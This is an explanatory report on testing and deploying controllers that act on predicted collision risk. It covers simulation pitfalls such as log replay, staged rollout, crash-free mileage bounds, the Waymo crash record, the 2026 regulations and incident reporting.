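Several estimators were tested in a small grid world where the true value of the new policy was about 3. One form of importance sampling had a mean squared error of 9.7 with 100 recorded runs, 1,661 with 200, and 294 with 500. The error was larger with 200 or 500 runs than with 100, presumably because a few runs had huge weights.

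Adding a few test runs worked much better when they targeted poorly covered situations than when they simply followed the new policy. With 100 recorded runs and five added tests, the method's error was 0.085 with targeted tests and 0.744 with tests that followed the policy. The paper also reports better estimates in a driving simulator based on Waymo recordings. For a risky controller, these extra tests belong in a simulator, because running them on a street would mean seeking out situations that earlier drivers avoided.

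### When recorded traffic cannot react

Many simulations, including the MetaDrive tests described earlier, use log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements and so may run into a car that slows down.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured this effect with four driving systems in 656 pairs of simulated drives. In the first drive of each pair, the other vehicles followed the recording, and in the second, they could brake for the tested car. Replay produced 195 drives with collisions that were not the tested car's fault, compared with nine when traffic could react. Of these replay collisions, 98% were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, but that difference could be due to chance.

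Replay could therefore make a good risk signal look harmful, because a car that waits or slows for a danger departs from the recording and gets hit from behind. But the four systems ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, so replay does not always change which one looks best.

Reactive traffic has to respond realistically to cars that behave unusually. Many benchmarks for simulated traffic let one model control every vehicle, including the car that stands in for the automated one. The model can then prevent collisions by coordinating all the vehicles, which is impossible when a separate controller drives the car. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the car's path in advance and tests whether the other vehicles respond. It uses 2,636 scenes in which the car departs from the recording and creates a conflict. With replayed traffic, the car collided with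 another vehicle in 83% of them. That share is high because the scenes were chosen for their conflicts, and it does not apply to ordinary driving.

### Careful drivers and staged dangers

Simulated drivers may be too good at avoiding crashes. Fan's simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from the gap and the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. In the model's basic form, drivers respond immediately and never look away. Suppose a fleet of cars forces other drivers to brake hard 1,000 times a month, and every simulated driver stops in time. If real drivers reacted too late in 2% of those cases, the simulation would have missed 20 collisions a month. Tests should include inattentive drivers and count how often the controller forces others to brake hard.

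The choice of traffic model can change many results. When Li and colleagues replaced AETHER's traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half of the drives switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the same test. The replacement also made traffic lighter, so the driver model accounts for only part of the change.

AETHER's pedestrians decide when to step into the road based on the gap in traffic, how long they have waited and whether the approaching car yields. The researchers fitted most of this model to recorded pedestrians, but they largely had to assume the effect of yielding because the recordings contained few examples of it. This is a serious limitation when testing how pedestrians adapt to a cautious controller.

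Adversarial scenarios deliberately create danger. In the MetaDrive tests by Qu and colleagues, the software recorded a normal drive and then sent another vehicle along the path most likely to cause a collision. This method finds failures quickly, but the other vehicle may behave differently for each controller, and some of the crashes are unavoidable for any driver. Engineers should run a strong reference controller in the same scenes to see which crashes were avoidable.

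A crash rate in staged scenes also says little about roads until someone estimates how common such scenes are. If $f_k$ is the number of encounters of type $k$ per kilometre and $c_k$ the share that end in a crash, the overall rate is

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_k f_k\,c_k$$

If a car crashes in 31% of staged cut-ins and meets one such cut-in every 100,000 km, these cut-ins would cause about one crash per 320,000 km. If they are ten times as common as assumed, they would cause ten times as many crashes. This estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to stage.

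### Simulated crash rates are not road crash rates

In simulation, the final SAFER system hit a vehicle or pedestrian about once every 4.7 km, whereas US roads have roughly one injury per 2 million km. These rates are not directly comparable, because many real collisions injure nobody and the US average includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets. But even with 20 real collisions for every injury, the simulated car would collide about 20,000 times as often. In Fan's experiments, between 0.118% and 6.89% of vehicles collided in runs of under 17 minutes. If each vehicle drove 5 km, the US injury rate would imply about one injury per 400,000 vehicles, or 0.00025%.

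Some researchers, such as Nuthakki and Du and colleagues, deliberately made their simulated traffic dangerous. A 38% reduction in crashes in such traffic is evidence that a signal prevents the kinds of crashes the simulator produces. We should expect the same reduction on real streets only if the signal works equally well on the much rarer crashes there, such as those caused by a driver who never looked.

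## What evidence should precede use on public streets?

A controller that acts on predicted risk should reach public streets in stages, with written conditions for moving to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one. Early stages cannot show that serious crashes will be rare, because that takes millions of kilometres of driving. The controller's effects on traffic also appear only in the later stages. As of December 2026, most rules that require safety evidence apply to vehicles, and few cover learned signal controllers.

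### Five stages

In the first stage, the new controller runs silently, receiving live data and calculating what it would do while the existing controller still acts. Engineers can check the risk model's calibration at real crash rates, find sensor failures and count how often the two controllers disagree. If junctions average five crashes a year, checking the model against 50 crashes requires a year of data from ten junctions. This stage cannot reveal feedback because the silent controller doesn't affect traffic, but it provides a baseline from before any feedback began.

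Closed-course testing adds real brakes, real delays and staged conflicts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* shows how such tests can rule out a system before it reaches public streets. In simulation and on a test track, Autoware.Universe had only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Other road users on a track follow a script, so track tests reveal little about how a city's drivers and pedestrians will react.

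In supervised use, a safety driver can take over. Takeovers, like automatic braking, can keep the controller's mistakes out of the crash record, so engineers should replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. Supervision can also fail. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Nobody can take over a traffic signal in the second before a crash, so supervised use of a signal controller would mean short trials in which engineers approve new timings in advance.

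Limited use covers a few junctions or one district, and wider use expands from there. No regulation prescribes exact conditions for these stages, but a reasonable set would be:

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when | Feedback it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Predictions match local outcomes for each kind of road user | Sensors fail or calibration drifts | None |
| Closed course | The controller avoids every collision that a competent driver could avoid | It causes an avoidable collision | Effects of its own delays and braking |
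| Supervised use | Replayed takeovers show few likely crashes, all of them understood | A supervisor prevents a serious crash that nobody can explain | First reactions of real road users |
| Limited use | Injury crashes stay below an agreed limit through at least two retrainings | The controller contributes to a serious crash | Local changes in traffic and the effects of retraining |
| Wider use | Each expansion meets the same conditions | Crashes rise, including on surrounding streets | Shifts across the network and slow changes in behaviour |

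Two retrainings are required because a forecast that swings between high and low looks normal until engineers have retrained it at least twice. A trial with 20 cars would miss other effects that appear only with many vehicles, such as the crowding of a side street when every car reacts to the same prediction.

Operators also need a practical way to return to the previous system. A city should keep the old signal timings installed and tested, and a fleet should keep the previous software release ready.

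### How many crash-free kilometres are enough?

Suppose serious crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The probability of having none in $n$ kilometres is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% probability. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

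Showing a rate below one serious crash per million kilometres therefore takes about three million crash-free kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day would need 150 days. Every crash lengthens the test:

| Serious crashes during the test | Distance needed to show fewer than one per million km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 million km |
| 3 | 7.8 million km |

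A car whose true rate of serious crashes is half the limit has only a 22% chance of driving three million kilometres without one, so a safe car can easily fail the shortest test. Engineers should plan a longer test and fix its length in advance, because stopping as soon as the record looks good would make the bound on the crash rate too low. The test must also include the same mix of darkness, rain and busy junctions as later use.

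Fatal crashes are even rarer. Teoh and colleagues found none in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. The upper bound on the cars' fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of about 2.2 for human drivers in the same areas. Average human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of any is weak evidence of safety.

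### After a software update

The bound applies only to the software that drove the distance. Suppose an old release drove 2.9 million kilometres and a new one 0.1 million, all without a serious crash. The combined distance gives an upper bound of one serious crash per million kilometres, but the new release's distance alone gives a bound of 30 per million. Combining the distances makes sense only if the update left the crash rate unchanged, which is what the test was meant to show. Retraining the risk model counts as an update, since it can change the controller's decisions even if the rest of the program stays the same.

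Large fleets can restart the count more easily. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That is nearly 17 million miles a month. At that pace, a release would need just under a month without a serious-injury crash to show a rate below Waymo's human benchmark, and about eight months without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. Any update in that time would restart the count.

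A company can also run the old and new releases side by side on randomly chosen cars. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new release doubles this rate, each release would have to drive about 35 million miles. Faster checks have to rely on more common events, such as hard braking and near misses, which are less trustworthy evidence if the controller was trained to reduce them.

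Waymo judges each release before use through a separate safety process and treats its crash record as a later check on that process.

### Measuring the effect of new signals

Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) knew of no city that had deployed a reinforcement-learning signal controller. Their paper, *The Real Deal*, identifies four practical obstacles: unreliable detectors, communication failures, compliance with signal standards, and the mix of pedestrians, buses and emergency vehicles that most simulations leave out. A city that overcomes these still has to find out whether the controller reduces crashes.

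As with the protected left turn discussed earlier, comparing crashes before and after installation exaggerates the benefit if the city picks junctions that have just had a bad year, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 junctions all have the same true average of five crashes a year. By chance alone, the 20 with the most crashes in a given year will average about 8.3. The next year they will average about five, a fall of 40% without any treatment.

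Comparison sites solve the problem if the city chooses them in the same way as the treated sites. Suppose it installs the new controller at ten of those 20 junctions, picked at random. Each group had about 83 crashes in the first year. In the second year, the treated group has 40 and the comparison group has 50. Crashes at the treated junctions fell by 52%, but the estimated effect of the controller is only a 20% reduction, because crashes also fell at the untreated junctions.

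Even that estimate is uncertain because there were so few crashes. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 47% reduction to a 21% increase. Reliably detecting a 20% reduction would take about 70 junctions in each group for a year. Detecting a 10% reduction, the lower end of the goal for InfraShield, would take about four times as many junctions.

If the city cannot choose at random, engineers often use a method called empirical Bayes. It estimates a junction's underlying crash rate by combining its own count with the average at similar junctions:

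$$\text{expected crashes} = w \times \text{average at similar junctions} + (1-w) \times \text{own count}$$

The weight $w$ is larger when the junction's own record is short or its crashes are few. With $w = 0.6$, an average of five and a count of nine, the estimate is 6.6. The engineers compare later crashes with that figure instead of nine.

Neighbouring junctions make poor comparison sites because the new controller may divert traffic to them. Engineers should count crashes at those junctions as part of the result.

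In a staggered introduction, every junction eventually gets the new controller, in random order. A city could switch ten of 60 junctions every three months and use those not yet switched as the comparison group. This accounts for citywide changes, such as a wet winter or a drop in traffic, and gives the city several chances to stop. Retraining complicates the analysis because the last ten junctions may receive a different model from the first ten. The simplest solution is to freeze the model until the introduction is complete and test retraining separately.

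### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the most evidence from real streets. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, conducted a study independent of Waymo.

| Comparison with human drivers | Miles without a driver | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
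| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% |
| Insurance claims, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate, and even allowing for luck, the reduction would be at least about 85%. Choosing the right benchmark is harder, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on it. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes, which explains nearly all of the corresponding gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the rates still differ by a factor of about 3.6 after this adjustment,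 probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with human crashes of similar severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

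Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that cities have better ways to prevent deaths even if robotaxis prove safer. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues themselves write that beating it does not make a system "safe". Quartz (2026) notes that robotaxis drive only on urban streets mapped in advance. Crash counts also leave out other failures. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, lists reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, entering a crime scene and stranding passengers in floodwater.

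All of these comparisons test a whole driving system, including its sensors, maps, planning software, remote helpers and choice of routes. None compares the same car with and without a risk signal, so they cannot show whether using predicted collision risk prevented any crashes. In Jang's results, the share of crashes between a left-turning vehicle and oncoming traffic was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Better judgement of gaps could explain this, but so could routes that avoid difficult turns. Jang's figures also depend on a language model that classified crash reports, and one of the checks could not rule out that the model's errors produced the difference.

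### The rules in December 2026

The most important new rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 185 on automated driving. A UN forum approved the text in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as safely as a competent human, and manufacturers must keep monitoring it after approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the parallel global rules sets no numerical limits. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the draft rules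 without driving a set number of crash-free kilometres.

The AI Act is the main EU law that can apply to a traffic-signal controller. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A risk model that blocks dangerous signal changes fits this description fairly well. A learning controller that only shortens queues is less clearly covered, because the Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that protect people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

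The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining may require a new assessment unless the developer planned the changes and described them in the original assessment. For cars, the Act mostly defers to vehicle-approval law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The company behind an authorised vehicle remains responsible for meeting the standard, including after updates. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

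US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, according to Sidley. Some states, including California, issue separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service. The US also voted for the UN text, but under an agreement that does not automatically change US law.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard, describes what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain and calls for companies to update that case when the system changes. ISO 21448, also voluntary, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a risk model that works as designed but underestimates the risk to motorcyclists.

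| Rule or standard | Covers a learned signal controller? | Covers later retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No, only motor vehicles | Through monitoring and safety management, once in force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it is a safety component, from December 2027 | Yes, with an exception for changes planned in advance |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | No | Through the company's continuing responsibility |
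| US federal rules | Only the signals it may show | No approval needed in advance |
| UL 4600 | Not written for it | Yes, by updating the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | No, only road vehicles | Yes, as a change to the vehicle's function |

In a May 2026 status report, the UN working group included "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for further work. The report is listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

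A city outside the EU could therefore install a learned signal controller without having to show any regulator how it learns, as long as the controller meets every rule on green, yellow and red times. The city could still voluntarily adopt the main elements of UL 4600 by writing a safety case and publishing it before the trial.

### Reporting incidents

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The database is valuable but hard to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Companies write these descriptions and often remove details. They also don't have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate reliable crash rates for most companies.

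*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate national mileage from Waymo's market share. It found that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of this fall may come from a June 2025 rule change that exempted many minor crashes from reporting. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

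For a controller that uses predicted risk, a useful report would also include the model version, the predicted risk in the last few seconds before a crash, the action the controller proposed and the action the vehicle or signal carried out. Without the last two, engineers cannot tell a missed danger from a correct warning that the controller ignored. The US reporting rule does not cover signal controllers. A city would have to store the same data for each junction and match them to police records, preferably with near misses as well, because a single junction has few crashes.

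### People who did not agree to take part

Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers cannot choose whether to be near the car. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. When traffic signal control is tested, everyone who passes through the junction takes part in the trial, and people on nearby streets may face more traffic even if they never use the junction.

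A city cannot ask everyone on its streets for consent, but it can announce the trial, publish the conditions for stopping it and let residents object before it begins. It can also let a body independent of both the developer and the transport department decide whether to stop the trial, as medical trials often do. The EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's fundamental rights before first using them, but it exempts systems that manage road traffic.

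An average improvement can also hide harm to one group. If a new controller prevents 30 injuries among drivers and causes 10 among cyclists, total injuries fall by 20, but cyclists bear a new risk for drivers' benefit. The stopping conditions should therefore set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for the streets around the trial area. These smaller groups have fewer crashes, so the city will need a longer trial or have to accept weaker evidence for them.
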